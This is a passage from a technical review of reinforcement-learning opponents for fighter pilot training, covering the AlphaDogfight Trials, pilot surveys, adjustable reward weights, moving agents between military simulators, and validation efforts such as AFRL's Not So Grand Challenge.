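An instructor would rather reward the agent for how much the student improves from week to week. Källström, Granlund and Heintz, the Swedish researchers who interviewed pilots about scripted opponents, propose a similar design, in which a separate agent chooses the training scenarios and is rewarded based on changes in trainees' performance over time. But even twenty students who each fly ten engagements a day produce only 200 results a day, far too few for deep reinforcement learning. A simulator can score wins at any hour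 without a student present, so designers train agents to win and hope that a strong opponent will also train students well.

The three researchers saw a mild form of the mismatch in their own experiment. They trained agents to fly three defending aircraft and intercept three intruders, with a reward that depended only on the distance between each intruder and the nearest defender. In some runs a person flew one of the defenders. Teams of agents and mixed teams both succeeded 80 per cent of the time. But the agents kept turning, because nothing in the reward discouraged constant hard turns, while the people more often flew straight.

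### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known fight between a learned agent and a fighter pilot took place in August 2020, at the end of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (DARPA, 2020) describes eight teams, from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, that had less than a year to build a software pilot for a simulated F-16.

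The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the easiest opponent, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the hardest had learned through self-play. In the three-day finals, the teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third, the top four teams met in a knockout, and the winner faced a human pilot.

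Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the knockout with an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning. The Batch's *AI Versus Ace* credits the agent with 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of experience, but each dogfight would then last about a tenth of a second. The 4 billion figure probably counts control decisions, since a Heron engineer told Aviation Today (2020) that the agent moved its controls about ten times a second.

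The human was an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. They fought five times with cannon only, from neutral positions at different heights. The agent won all five fights without taking a hit, most of them at the merge, when two fighters first pass each other. After four defeats Banger said, in Verdict's report, "The kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working."

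One of the agent's two advantages was perfect state information, meaning the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment, which no enemy pilot would have. Banger wore a virtual reality headset whose displays were meant to supply the same information, but a pilot has to find, read and interpret each number. Heron's agent didn't have to perceive what its adversary was doing, which F-35 instructor Justin Lee described in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* as the hardest part of dogfighting.

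The agent's other advantage was that it did not have to follow training rules. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it stayed within the g limits of a real F-16, but flew straight at its opponent, fired head-on and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In practice fights, US pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may fire the gun only from certain angles. The distance rule prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

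Speed makes the tactic even less suitable for people. Fortune (2020) reports that the simulated aircraft exceeded 500 miles per hour. Two fighters meeting head-on at that speed close at about 450 metres per second, so they cover the last 500 feet in a third of a second. A student who tried to copy the agent would have almost no time to correct a mistake.

People who worked on the event interpreted the result differently. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on it, said that the AI worked in this specific scenario and that fighter pilots trust what works. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, warned that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. DeMay and colleagues conclude that the top teams could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics". The 5–0 score does not show whether the agent won through skill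 or by exploiting an artefact, because the agent had perfect information in all five fights.

Neither reading shows whether the agent would make a good training opponent. DARPA wanted to earn pilots' respect for AI as a future teammate, and nobody measured whether Banger flew better afterwards. Banger may have learned something during the contest, surviving longer in each successive round. The rules prevented the agent from learning during the tournament, so any change came from the human. In the last fight, Banger survived the early merges by pulling away in hard turns. But several of those turns reached 9g, which would exhaust a pilot in a real cockpit but not one in a headset. Banger may have learned to survive this particular opponent in a way that works less well in a real aircraft.

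### What pilots want from an opponent

Källström, Granlund and Heintz interviewed three experienced pilots and drew up nine statements based on the interviews. Then 25 pilots, some from the Swedish Air Force and others Saab test pilots, rated the importance of each statement from 1 to 10 for three kinds of training. In basic training, someone who can already fly learns the manoeuvres and systems of a new aircraft. Tactical procedure training covers the use of sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations. In mission training, teams practise whole operations.

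| What the CGF should do | Basic training | Tactical procedures | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave deterministically when required | Important | Important | Important, but opinions vary more |
| Use advanced tactics | Modest | Higher | Very high |
| Follow a given doctrine | Fairly important | Higher | Highest |
| Exploit flaws in the trainee's tactics | Low | High | High |
| Serve as an intelligent wingmate | Lower | High | High |
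| Talk over the radio | Middling, with wide disagreement | Middling, with wide disagreement | Middling, with wide disagreement |
| Perform realistically, including mistakes | Below the middle | High | High |
| Add an element of surprise | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Behave in ways that people can explain afterwards | High | High | High |

Pilots in basic training need little from an opponent. Someone learning to operate a new radar needs a target that flies a known track, and an instructor may even freeze it in place. An opponent that manoeuvres cleverly would be a distraction. The four-state fighter described earlier would work well here, and so might a learned agent trained for a goal other than winning. Cilan (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that Turkish Aerospace trained to fly set manoeuvres in a jet training simulator. These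 agents have no opponent and are meant to fly the manoeuvre well enough for a student to learn from it. Cilan reports that they match a professional pilot, based on simulation data and test pilots' evaluations.

In later training, the pilots want a strong opponent that fights as a given air force would, with that force's standard manoeuvres, target priorities and rules on when to retreat. It should also make mistakes. Human role-players adjust to the student's level and sometimes make a small error on purpose, expecting the student to exploit it. An agent trained only to win isn't rewarded for leaving such an opening, and training will remove any error that makes it lose fights.

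On the table's criteria, Heron's agent does well on exploiting flaws and on advanced tactics, at least in a gunfight, but badly on doctrine and realistic mistakes. An instructor would also struggle to explain its choices in a debriefing, because its policy is a neural network.

The survey recorded the opinions of experienced pilots from one country about what trainees need. It did not measure any trainee's progress, and the pilots could rate only the nine ideas that came out of three interviews. Still, most teachers of any skill would expect the main pattern, that trainees should face simple opponents first and cunning ones later. The pilots also agreed most closely about mission training, for which learned opponents seem most promising.

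### Four requirements

Gorton and colleagues cite a more systematic list of four requirements from Freeman and colleagues, who worked on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's programme to develop adaptive opponents. The requirements are tactical inference, tactical action, modal behaviour and instructional capability. For example, a student and a wingman might be flying against two red CGFs. The student is known to stare at the nearest threat and forget the other one.

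*Tactical inference* is working out what a situation means. For example, a red agent that receives the positions and headings of two blue aircraft drifting apart should recognise an attempt to attack from both sides and predict where each aircraft will be a minute later. Freeman and colleagues point out that training simulations usually avoid this problem by giving agents complete and accurate data, as the AlphaDogfight simulator did.

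*Tactical action* means responding well, in coordination with others. For example, the red leader turns to meet one blue fighter and leaves the other to its wingman. Without coordination, both red aircraft might chase the same blue fighter.

*Modal behaviour* means that one agent can fight in several recognisable ways. For example, an instructor can set the red pair to imitate a poorly trained force with a few predictable tactics on Monday, and a well-trained force that takes few risks on Thursday.

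*Instructional capability* means choosing actions that exercise the student's weak points. Here the red leader flies where the student is bound to notice it, while its wingman approaches low from the side. If the student has missed the wingman three times in a row, the wingman comes in higher, where it is easier to spot. The agent therefore needs a record of what the student can do, which it can't get from information about the fight. Picking the right opponent for each trainee is itself a research problem.

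The AlphaDogfight simulator gave Heron's agent most of the information it would otherwise have had to infer. The agent excelled at action in one type of fight, and the competition did not test the other two requirements.

One of the losing teams, EpiSci, later limited its agent to behaviour useful for training beginners. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes a flight over California in which Dan Robinson, a Royal Air Force veteran, flew a real aircraft against a simulated Chinese J-20 projected onto an augmented-reality visor made by the company he runs. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," said Chris Gentile, a vice-president of EpiSci, who added that the agent could still react to its opponent's tactics and errors. The flight is evidence that designers can hold an agent back, but Robinson was not a beginner, and whether beginners learn more from the restrained version is still unknown.

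### Making an agent's style adjustable

Heron's agent was aggressive because of how it weighed risk. Ben Bell, the company's senior machine learning engineer, told Sandboxx News that it put equal emphasis on damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk. If the agent estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill as it entered a neutral merge, it would take that chance. This is sensible in a simulator, where the next fight begins with a new aircraft. If the other 49 per cent means being shot down, a pilot who accepted five such fights would have a 3.5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

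Bell said that engineers could make the agent more careful. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a systematic way to do this. The reward becomes a vector, a list with one number for each objective, and a set of weights combines the numbers into a single score:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{kill}}\, r_{\text{kill}} + w_{\text{loss}}\, r_{\text{loss}} + w_{\text{fuel}}\, r_{\text{fuel}}$$

Suppose a red fighter approaching a merge has the three options below, with invented figures. A kill counts as +1, being shot down as −1, and fuel as minus the share of the tank used. The weight on kills is 1 and the weight on fuel is 0.1. The last three columns show each option's expected score as the instructor raises the weight on being shot down.

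| Manoeuvre | Chance of a kill | Chance of being shot down | Fuel used | Loss weight 0.4 | Loss weight 1 | Loss weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun attack | 51% | 49% | 10% | **0.30** | 0.01 | −0.97 |
| Turn to get behind the opponent | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.24 | **0.15** | −0.15 |
| Break off and leave | 0% | 2% | 20% | −0.03 | −0.04 | **−0.08** |

The agent attacks head-on when the weight on its own loss is low, chooses to manoeuvre when the weights are equal, and withdraws when the weight on its own loss is 3. The physics and the options are the same in every column, so one simulator could produce a reckless, a competent or a timid opponent.

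Changing a weight can have unintended effects. Suppose the instructor sets the loss weight at 1 and raises the fuel weight from 0.1 to 0.6, hoping for an opponent that conserves fuel and avoids long chases. The scores become −0.04 for the head-on attack, −0.10 for the turning fight and −0.14 for leaving. The agent now attacks head-on, because a short fight uses the least fuel. Someone has to check how the agent behaves at each setting before students train against it.

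Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training*, tested the idea in the tactical simulation software of Saab's Gripen training simulators. An agent had to reach a target on the far side of an air defence site with a range of 20 km. It received one reward for progress towards the target, a constant penalty for each second of flight, and a penalty inside the site's range that grew with the square of the depth of penetration. A parameter θ set the weight on time, and the weight on safety was 1 − θ. (The paper prints θ − 1, which would reward the agent for flying into danger.)

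These formulas give an estimate of the θ at which the preferred route changes. If the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second and the start and target lie on opposite edges of the site's range, flying straight over the site takes 160 seconds and flying round the edge takes 251. The straight route then scores better than the detour only when θ is above about 0.82.

The trained agents could also take intermediate routes, and they behaved much as the calculation suggests. At θ values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, they learned routes with high, medium and low exposure to the air defences, respectively. Källström and Heintz compared training a separate fixed policy for each setting with training a single tunable policy, which takes θ as an input so that a user can change its priorities without retraining. The tunable policy did about as well as the fixed ones at the two riskier settings. At the most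 cautious setting, one of five trained tunable agents failed to reach the target.

This is a reason for a training centre to use fixed policies, at least at first. Staff can test five fixed opponents one by one, but they cannot test every setting on a dial, and the agent may fail at some of them. The experiment was also much simpler than air combat, with one stationary threat and no opponent that fights back.

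A weighted sum of objectives can't express every preference. Källström, Granlund and Heintz argue that a pilot may treat safety as infinitely more important than anything else until the chance of survival reaches some threshold, and only then start to care about fuel or targets. No fixed set of weights gives that pattern, so designers need a non-linear rule for combining the objectives. Changing the weights also alters an agent's priorities but not its skill, so an agent with perfect aim keeps it even if the new weights make it timid. To produce the realistic mistakes that pilots asked for, designers need other changes, such as delayed reactions or less accurate information.

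### The dispute over unfamiliar tactics

Some pilots, however, see strange behaviour as the main attraction of learned opponents. Lee argues that the enemy "always has a vote" and may do something unexpected, which the pilot must then answer creatively. The US Air Force's 500-foot rule does not bind an enemy, so a training opponent that breaks it might reveal that pilots have come to rely on a protection they will not have in war.

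The Swedish pilots also said that learning agents could find and exploit flaws in tactics that people had developed. Källström, Granlund and Heintz suggest rewarding such agents only for winning, not for following doctrine, so that new tactics can emerge. Selmonaj and Schneider also present their system of human and learned pilots partly as a way to explore new tactics. After the AlphaDogfight final, General James Holmes, the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said he would like to try such AI first in the squadrons that play the enemy in training.

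The Chinese brigade mentioned earlier reportedly had this benefit. According to TWZ, the PLA Daily wrote that the brigade's AI opponent forces pilots to develop increasingly innovative tactics. In one episode, Fang Guoyu narrowly beat the AI with a carefully planned tactic, and in the next session the AI used the same tactic to beat him. If this happened, it was good training, because Fang had to find an answer to a manoeuvre that a human had just flown. The state-media story contains no figures.

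The argument against training students on an agent's surprising tactics is that they have limited hours, and an hour spent learning to counter something no enemy will ever do is wasted. It may also leave a bad habit, as training against scripted opponents may. Both sides can be right about different tactics, so training needs a way to tell useful surprises from unrealistic ones.

To test whether a tactic works with only the information a real enemy would have, researchers could add errors and delays to the agent's data on its opponent's position and run the fights again. If the agent still wins by the same manoeuvre, the manoeuvre probably works because of the geometry of the fight. If the manoeuvre stops working, it depended on perfect information. Heron's head-on attack might fail this test, because it required the agent to keep its nose within one degree of a target approaching at several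 hundred metres per second.

Another test is whether the tactic would still be worthwhile if the simulation included its real consequences. An enemy pilot would hesitate to fly through debris or accept a 49 per cent chance of death, but an enemy using uncrewed aircraft might take such risks. Peter Singer, a writer on future warfare, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI-piloted aircraft could be particularly useful as sacrifices that absorb enemy fire. A head-on attack that is absurd for a human adversary could therefore be realistic for a cheap drone, and instructors would need to tell students which they are facing.

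The student also needs a defence that works in a real aircraft. If the only defence is a series of 9g turns that a pilot could not sustain, the exercise teaches the wrong response even if the attack is realistic. When a workable defence exists, the student has to practise it, so the instructor must be able to make the agent repeat the surprising attack on demand. This may be one reason the 25 pilots wanted deterministic behaviour even in mission training, where they valued surprise most.

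## Moving a trained agent into a military simulator

An agent usually learns in a different simulator from the one students fly in, and students cannot train with it until it runs in their simulator. Moving the agent can change how it behaves even if its policy stays the same.

### Why agents learn somewhere else

Norway's FFI used the system described in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* to train an agent to fly in formation. The agent needed 1,290 hours of simulated flight. LEAD ran about 300 times faster than real time, so the training took 4 hours and 18 minutes. In real time, it would have taken 54 days, and formation flying is one of the easier skills to learn.

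A learning algorithm has to restart a scenario thousands of times without a human operator, and preferably run many copies at once, which few military simulators can do. Van Oijen and Toubman found that some existing platforms couldn't speed up time or switch off their 3D graphics, and that others became inaccurate when they ran fast. They instead adapted a lightweight simulator written by their own institute, NLR.

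Secrecy is another obstacle, because training simulators may contain classified data on aircraft, radars and missiles. *Stockholm Syndrome* (Skinner, 2025), a critique by the vice chair of NATO's modelling and simulation group, lists classification and intellectual property among the barriers to sharing simulation data. A laboratory without access to such data has to train its agents on public approximations of it.

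Learning environments are often fast because they leave out detail. FFI's simulation ignores gravity and air pressure, and simply caps how hard an aircraft can accelerate and turn. More realistic environments can still be fast. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open environment built on JSBSim, an open-source flight model with separate aerodynamic data for each aircraft type. The environment simulates 104 seconds of one-against-one combat per second of computing, and about 20 seconds with eight or ten aircraft on each side.

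### One decision through the link

Suppose a student flies a blue fighter in VR-Forces, a military simulation package, while a learned agent on another computer controls a red one. The two computers communicate through Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), a standard network protocol that military simulators use to share the state of their entities.

First, VR-Forces sends a message containing the position, orientation and velocity of the student's aircraft. Call and Lewandowski (2025), in *Integrating DIS V8, Challenges and Opportunities*, explain how simulators limit the number of such messages. Between messages, each receiver estimates where the aircraft is now, a technique called dead reckoning. In a simple version, the estimate depends on the last reported position, velocity and acceleration:

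$$x(t) = x_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_0 t^2$$

The sender calculates the same estimate. It sends a new message only when the estimate has drifted too far from the true position, or when a set interval, such as five seconds, has passed. Historically, a moving entity has sent an average of 0.83 messages per second, with short peaks of about 2.8.

Next, software on the agent's computer rebuilds the inputs that the policy received in training. If the red aircraft is flying north and the student is 30 km north and 10 km east of it, the policy might need a range of 31.6 km and a bearing of 18 degrees to the right. The software also has to do the dead reckoning, because otherwise a student flying at 250 metres per second would appear to stay still for an average of 1.2 seconds and then jump 300 metres.

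The policy then picks an action, such as a hard right turn, and the result has to go back to VR-Forces. In the Swiss system of Selmonaj and Schneider, the agents learned to fly an F-16 in an environment based on JSBSim, because VR-Forces did not support training. The system can return the result in two ways. In the first, JSBSim keeps simulating the red aircraft's flight on the agent's computer, and VR-Forces receives only the resulting position, orientation and velocity. In the second, VR-Forces receives the action and calculates the movement with its own flight model.

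The choice of method matters if the two flight models differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that an F-16 turns at 12 degrees per second in JSBSim and 9 in VR-Forces. With the first method, the agent flies as it did in training, but the student faces an F-16 that turns faster than any other F-16 in the exercise. With the second, both aircraft follow the same physics, but after ten seconds the agent has turned 90 degrees instead of 120, so a turn that put it behind its opponent in training may now leave it in front of the student's guns.

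Returning the state is the easier method to get working, and NLR used it too. Van Oijen and Toubman report that no transfer problems arose, because the learning environment still simulated the aircraft's flight. They also built an interface for sending actions to VR-Forces and to another package, STAGE, but left how well agents would fly there for later work. Sending actions looks like the better long-term solution for students, because an opponent that uses its own flight physics rather than the simulator's can mislead them about what an F-16 can do.

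### Norway's LEAD

FFI designed LEAD so that developers could replace either the learning algorithm or the simulator without rewriting the other. It uses Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface with two main functions. `reset()` starts a new episode and returns the first state. `step(action)` advances the simulation and returns the new state, the reward and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. Any learning library that uses these functions can train an agent in LEAD.

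Behind the interface, one component translates the agent's actions into simulator commands, and another calculates the states and rewards. A fast, minimal connection links them during training. To work with other simulators, LEAD uses the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard in which central software distributes data and synchronizes the participants' clocks. FFI had to extend the usual HLA description of an aircraft because it lacked information a combat agent needs: the aircraft's remaining weapons, the entities it has detected, and its own possibly mistaken estimate of its state.

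In LEAD's main experiment, a wingman had to reach and hold a point relative to a lead aircraft that flew straight. Both aircraft stayed at 5,000 metres. Once a second, the agent chose a course and speed, and it received a reward that fell with its distance d from the point, in metres:

$$r = e^{-a d^2}, \qquad a = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The reward is 0.97 at a distance of 250 metres and 0.61 at one kilometre, but only about 0.000004 at five kilometres. An agent that starts far away therefore gets almost no guidance. This fits the learning curve, which stayed flat for about 250 policy updates before rising.

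FFI then tested the trained agent 9,000 times from random starting positions. The agent got within 250 metres of the point within the ten-minute limit in 7,597 tests, or 84 per cent. It could also usually follow a leader that turned, although no leader had turned in training. But about half the training runs produced agents that had apparently learned nothing, even when FFI repeated a set-up that had worked. A training centre that wants a new opponent would have to plan for several attempts at training one.

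FFI used VR-Forces to watch the agent respond to changing formation points, but still simulated the aircraft's flight in its own software. It left the switch to a third-party simulation for future work. LEAD showed that the agent learned quickly and that the connection to VR-Forces worked, but did not test whether the agent could fly in another simulator.

### What breaks when the simulator changes

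Three projects, at NLR, at FFI and in Switzerland, built these links, but none reports how much an agent's performance changed after it moved to another simulator's flight model. The closest measurement comes from Sun and Tan, who changed the aircraft within one simulator.

The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and a conventional flight controller carries them out by moving the control surfaces and throttle. The policy was trained only on the F-16, then flew five aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent. In one condition each aircraft had a controller tuned for it, and in the other they all used the F-16's controller. Each figure in the table is the percentage of fights won out of 960. The last column gives the results of a hand-written rule for comparison.

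| Aircraft | Learned policy, matching controller | Learned policy, F-16 controller | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 8.8 |

The policy did better in the F-22 than in the aircraft it had trained on, probably because the F-22 is a better aircraft. The hand-written rule also won most often with it. With the wrong controller, the policy never won in the F-22. Its average win rate over the four unfamiliar aircraft was 45.5 per cent with matching controllers and 13.2 per cent without them. Training on all five aircraft raised the overall average with matching controllers from 47.0 to 55.3 per cent. However, that policy still won only 0.3 per cent of its F-22 fights with the F-16 controller.

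Sun and Tan could recover only the totals from this experiment, so nobody can check individual fights or how much the results vary between training runs. But a fall from 80 per cent to zero is too large to be due to chance. When a policy flies badly in a new simulator, developers should check the layer that carries out its commands before concluding that the policy is at fault.

Errors in the physics can also do little harm. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone policy trained with a software bug that made turning about twice as hard as it should be. When the researchers corrected the bug, performance in simulation fell only slightly, and the policy had already intercepted targets in real flights. The bug made the simulated drone sluggish but still controllable, whereas the F-22 with an F-16 controller may have been barely controllable.

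Policies that give high-level commands should be easier to move. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), another drone study, argues that a policy controlling individual motors is more sensitive to errors in the flight model and has to act more often. Its own policy set target velocities, which the drone's flight controller carried out. FFI made a similar choice for LEAD, whose height, speed and course commands resemble those VR-Forces accepts.

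Inputs can be wrong even when every message arrives intact. LEAD's formation agent receives courses in degrees but returns them in radians. Its command to fly due east is 1.57 radians. If another simulator read that number as degrees, the aircraft would fly almost due north. Van Oijen and Toubman distinguish between agreement on a message's format, its meaning and its effects. Fixing the units settles the meaning, but two simulators that interpret "turn to 90 degrees" the same way may still turn the aircraft at different rates.

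Missing inputs are harder to fix. A DIS message about an aircraft's movement does not include the number of missiles the agent has left, so the link must get that number elsewhere or keep its own count. Neural networks also usually need a fixed number of inputs, while the number of radar contacts varies. Sun and Tan give each aircraft or missile a row of 40 numbers and fill unused rows with zeros. But a policy trained with three rows has no room for the additional aircraft if an instructor uses that policy in a larger exercise.

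Timing can also differ between simulators. FFI's agent made a decision every second in training and every tenth of a second in testing, and it still flew well, but it had no memory. At those rates, a network that receives the current state and the previous five would have five seconds of history in training and only half a second in testing, so a slow turn might look like straight flight. In Selmonaj and Schneider's published message loop, the agents choose new actions when a new state arrives. If VR-Forces sent states only as often as DIS requires, the agents would decide more often during hard manoeuvres than in steady flight.

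Delays matter most at close range. A fighter crossing at 250 metres per second moves 25 metres in a tenth of a second. At 40 km this barely changes its bearing, but at 500 metres the change is nearly three degrees, more than the one-degree aim that Heron's gun attack required. In *From Novice to Skilled*, poor position estimates outdoors made the drone's flight controller respond late, and the policy performed worse.

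A simulator may give an agent too much information or too little. DIS shares the true state of entities, so an agent connected directly to it can receive the exact position of an aircraft that its radar cannot detect. Software on the agent's side has to filter out what a real pilot would not know. An agent trained on true positions may perform poorly in a simulator that supplies only radar contacts.

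*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an optimistic view of such differences. Its agents detect walls with simulated lidar, a laser range sensor. The paper suggests that a wall could later stand for an airspace boundary or a missile's engagement zone, and that the agent should not be able to tell the difference. This seems doubtful for missiles, because an engagement zone, unlike a wall, changes with the speed and height of both aircraft.

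### Preparing agents for a different simulator

Domain randomisation, which means varying the physics during training, makes an agent less likely to rely on the details of one flight model. Van Oijen and Toubman point to its use in robotics, and Aerospace America reports that a project funded by the US Air Force used simplified, randomised simulations to train agents for the X-62A test aircraft.

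Developers can also run the finished policy in a second simulator. *E2E-Fly* (2026) moves drone policies unchanged from a fast simulator, VisFly, to the more detailed AirSim to find behaviour that works only in VisFly. For CGFs, the second simulator can be the one students will use. Van Oijen and Toubman think that thorough testing there may be the only way to detect transfer problems, and that developers should be able to retrain the agent there if it fails.

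Selmonaj and Schneider are working on training inside VR-Forces, with several copies running in parallel at about ten steps per second. Sun and Tan used 22.5 million steps to train a pair of aircraft. At ten steps per second, one copy of VR-Forces would take 26 days to run that many steps, while BVR Sim would take under two days. It would be sensible to do most of the training in the fast environment and the last part in VR-Forces.

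### The assessment in 2021

Van Oijen and Toubman concluded that military simulation was not ready for learning CGFs. Eight of the nine packages they reviewed had a programming interface through which developers could probably add machine learning. But each team then had to build its own solution from scratch, and developers could not easily move agents trained in one team's custom simulator to another team's.

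They identified six needs: a system for training behaviours, fast simulation environments, algorithms suited to each task, ways to combine learned behaviours with other kinds, deployment in wider military systems, and transfer between environments. They hoped that within five to ten years (2026 to 2031), military operators would be able to use machine learning for CGFs without help from specialists.

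### What has changed by 2026

The network standards have moved slowly. SISO (2025), which develops them, announced that the engineering body IEEE had approved HLA 4, with better security and support for cloud computing. The new version should make it easier to run many simulations at once. DIS is further behind. In November 2026, IEEE's *Standard for Distributed Interactive Simulation* still listed the revision begun in 2021 as an open project, and the 2012 version as inactive because nobody had revised it within ten years.

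The planned DIS Version 8 will carry much more detail about modern radars, jamming and infrared signatures. That could give agents more realistic sensor inputs, although Call and Lewandowski expect many CGFs to lag behind crewed simulators in modelling such radars. Version 8 is incompatible with existing DIS messages, so older simulators will need translation software. A message may also contain only part of an entity's state, so the software that rebuilds an agent's inputs will have to store the rest.

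Skinner thinks updating these standards is not enough, because both rest on designs from 30 years ago, and proposes making data easier for AI systems to find and share. For learned CGFs, a more specific gap is the interface between simulator and agent. In 2021, van Oijen and Toubman found few standards for what information the simulator should send and which commands the agent may send back. The descriptions of HLA 4 and DIS Version 8 do not mention such a standard.

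Researchers now have several open environments for air combat, and companies have begun selling environments too. *New AI Training Tool Targets Air Combat* (2025), from Halldale, reports that RTDynamics has released a dogfighting environment compatible with Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. But Sun and Tan's comparison of four open environments shows that a common programming interface does not make agents interchangeable.

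| Environment | Inputs in a one-against-one fight | What the agent commands |
|---|---|---|
| BVR Gym | 600 numbers covering several moments in time | Heading, altitude and throttle; missiles fire automatically |
| Light Aircraft Game | 15 or 21 numbers | Altitude, heading and speed in coarse steps; firing in missile tasks |
| B-ACE | 22 numbers | Heading, flight level, load factor (g) and firing |
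| BVR Sim | 120 numbers, 40 for each aircraft or missile | Changes in heading, altitude and speed in finer steps; firing |

A policy trained in B-ACE can't run in BVR Sim, because its network has 22 inputs and BVR Sim requires 120. Researchers can reuse their learning algorithms across such environments, but they have to retrain the agents.

Shared testbeds deal with this by giving everyone the same environment. Gorton and colleagues describe the Not So Grand Challenge, in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded nine companies to develop agents in a standard environment. The plan includes a "digital librarian" that recommends agents for a given scenario and pilot. A 2025 ITEC presentation on red agents describes CGF testbeds that developers can use locally or remotely.

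Common flight models would reduce the mismatch between the learning environment and the military simulator. US military training slides from 2026, published by NTSA, show a simulator design with common aerodynamic and munitions models behind standard interfaces, and mark some parts of the design as future development. If learning environments could use the same models, a simulated F-16 would fly the same way in the agent's training as in a student's exercise. Classification could still prevent this, because the most accurate models are likely to be available to the fewest researchers.

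## How the behaviour of learned agents is tested

An agent can run in the students' simulator without errors and still be unfit for training. Validation tests whether it is fit. The US Department of Defense defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. Toubman adopts this definition and distinguishes validation from verification, which checks that programmers built what they meant to build. For example, a CGF fails verification if it turns left when its rules call for a right turn, and it fails validation if it turns right as designed in a situation where no enemy pilot would.

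The definition has to include the intended use, because a simple target that suits a first radar lesson is useless for rehearsing a mission.

Calling a training opponent valid can mean that it fights well, that expert pilots accept its behaviour, or that students learn more from flying against it. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Heron's agent fought well in simulated gunfights, but its value for training is unknown. Researchers routinely publish win rates, and a few have collected structured ratings from pilots, but no known controlled trial has measured what trainees learn from flying against a learned air combat opponent.

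### Ways to check a behaviour model

Toubman uses Petty's division of validation methods into informal, static, dynamic and formal. All of them would work on the four-state fighter described earlier. An instructor can watch it fly and give an opinion (informal). A programmer can read its table without running it and notice that no row covers running out of missiles (static). The programmer can also run 500 intercepts and count how often the fighter keeps closing on its target with no missiles left (dynamic). Finally, the programmer can prove from the table that the fighter never fires outside the Attack state (formal).

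Proofs give the most reliable conclusions but are the hardest method to apply to a complex model. Inspecting the model doesn't help much if it is a neural network. In practice, developers have the agent fly and ask people what they think of its behaviour.

Toubman points out that it is difficult to say what counts as an error in behaviour. Engineers can compare a simulated missile's range with test firings and count the errors, but a simulated fighter that turns away five seconds earlier than most pilots would may be too cautious, sensibly cautious or short of fuel. Testers also cannot cover every situation, because a small change in one aircraft's path changes what all the others do. Toubman concludes that validation can only establish a degree of validity, and that it always requires comparing the model with recorded data, an expert's knowledge or another model.

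### Scoring agents in the Not So Grand Challenge

The largest known effort to measure how well AI opponents fight is the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Not So Grand Challenge, named for its modest budget. Eight firms took part according to Aptima, which led the work, or nine according to Gorton and colleagues. The firms built red pilots and flew them in 72 scenarios with different starting positions, weapons, fuel and other constraints.

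Most of these agents did not learn their behaviour. AFRL's magazine *Fight's On!* (2025) describes two approaches. Some firms use machine learning to link scenario states to the actions pilots take in them. Others measure the agent's own flights, have an expert interpret the measurements, and build that interpretation into a hand-designed model of a pilot's thinking. The results therefore apply to AI opponents in general and only partly to learned ones.

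The laboratory provided the Agent Generation & Evaluation Networked Testbed (AGENT) to give the firms a common place to fly their agents. Freeman, Aptima's chief scientist, explains that a lack of automatic measures of what their agents were doing wrong had slowed developers down. In AGENT, each firm could privately fly its red agents against blue CGFs in scenarios from a shared library. Software added since then gives an agent its radar tracks, weapon load and fuel, and accepts commands to manoeuvre, fire or switch the radar, so developers do not have to learn the DIS protocol.

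Aptima scored the agents on 11 dimensions, some calculated by software and others judged by experts. The dimensions included the ratio of blue aircraft shot down to red aircraft lost, shots at the agent's own side, time spent inside an opponent's lethal range, the handling of fuel and weapons, the choice of targets and overall tactical intelligence. The kill ratio alone would not reveal poor tactics, because an agent might achieve a good ratio by flying straight through the enemy's missile range and being lucky, or by firing all its missiles in the first minute.

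After two years, seven agents had been scored, and their scores varied widely. Every agent did well in some scenarios and badly in others. Even within one scenario, an agent could be excellent at some tactics and poor at others. No agent was the best opponent throughout. When it announced the next phase, Aptima compared each agent to a pilot who is an expert in a few types of encounter and a journeyman or novice in the rest.

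An average score hides this pattern. In the invented example below, a buyer who looked only at the last column would think the three agents were interchangeable.

| Agent | Score when meeting head-on with full fuel | Score when attacked from behind with low fuel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 50 |

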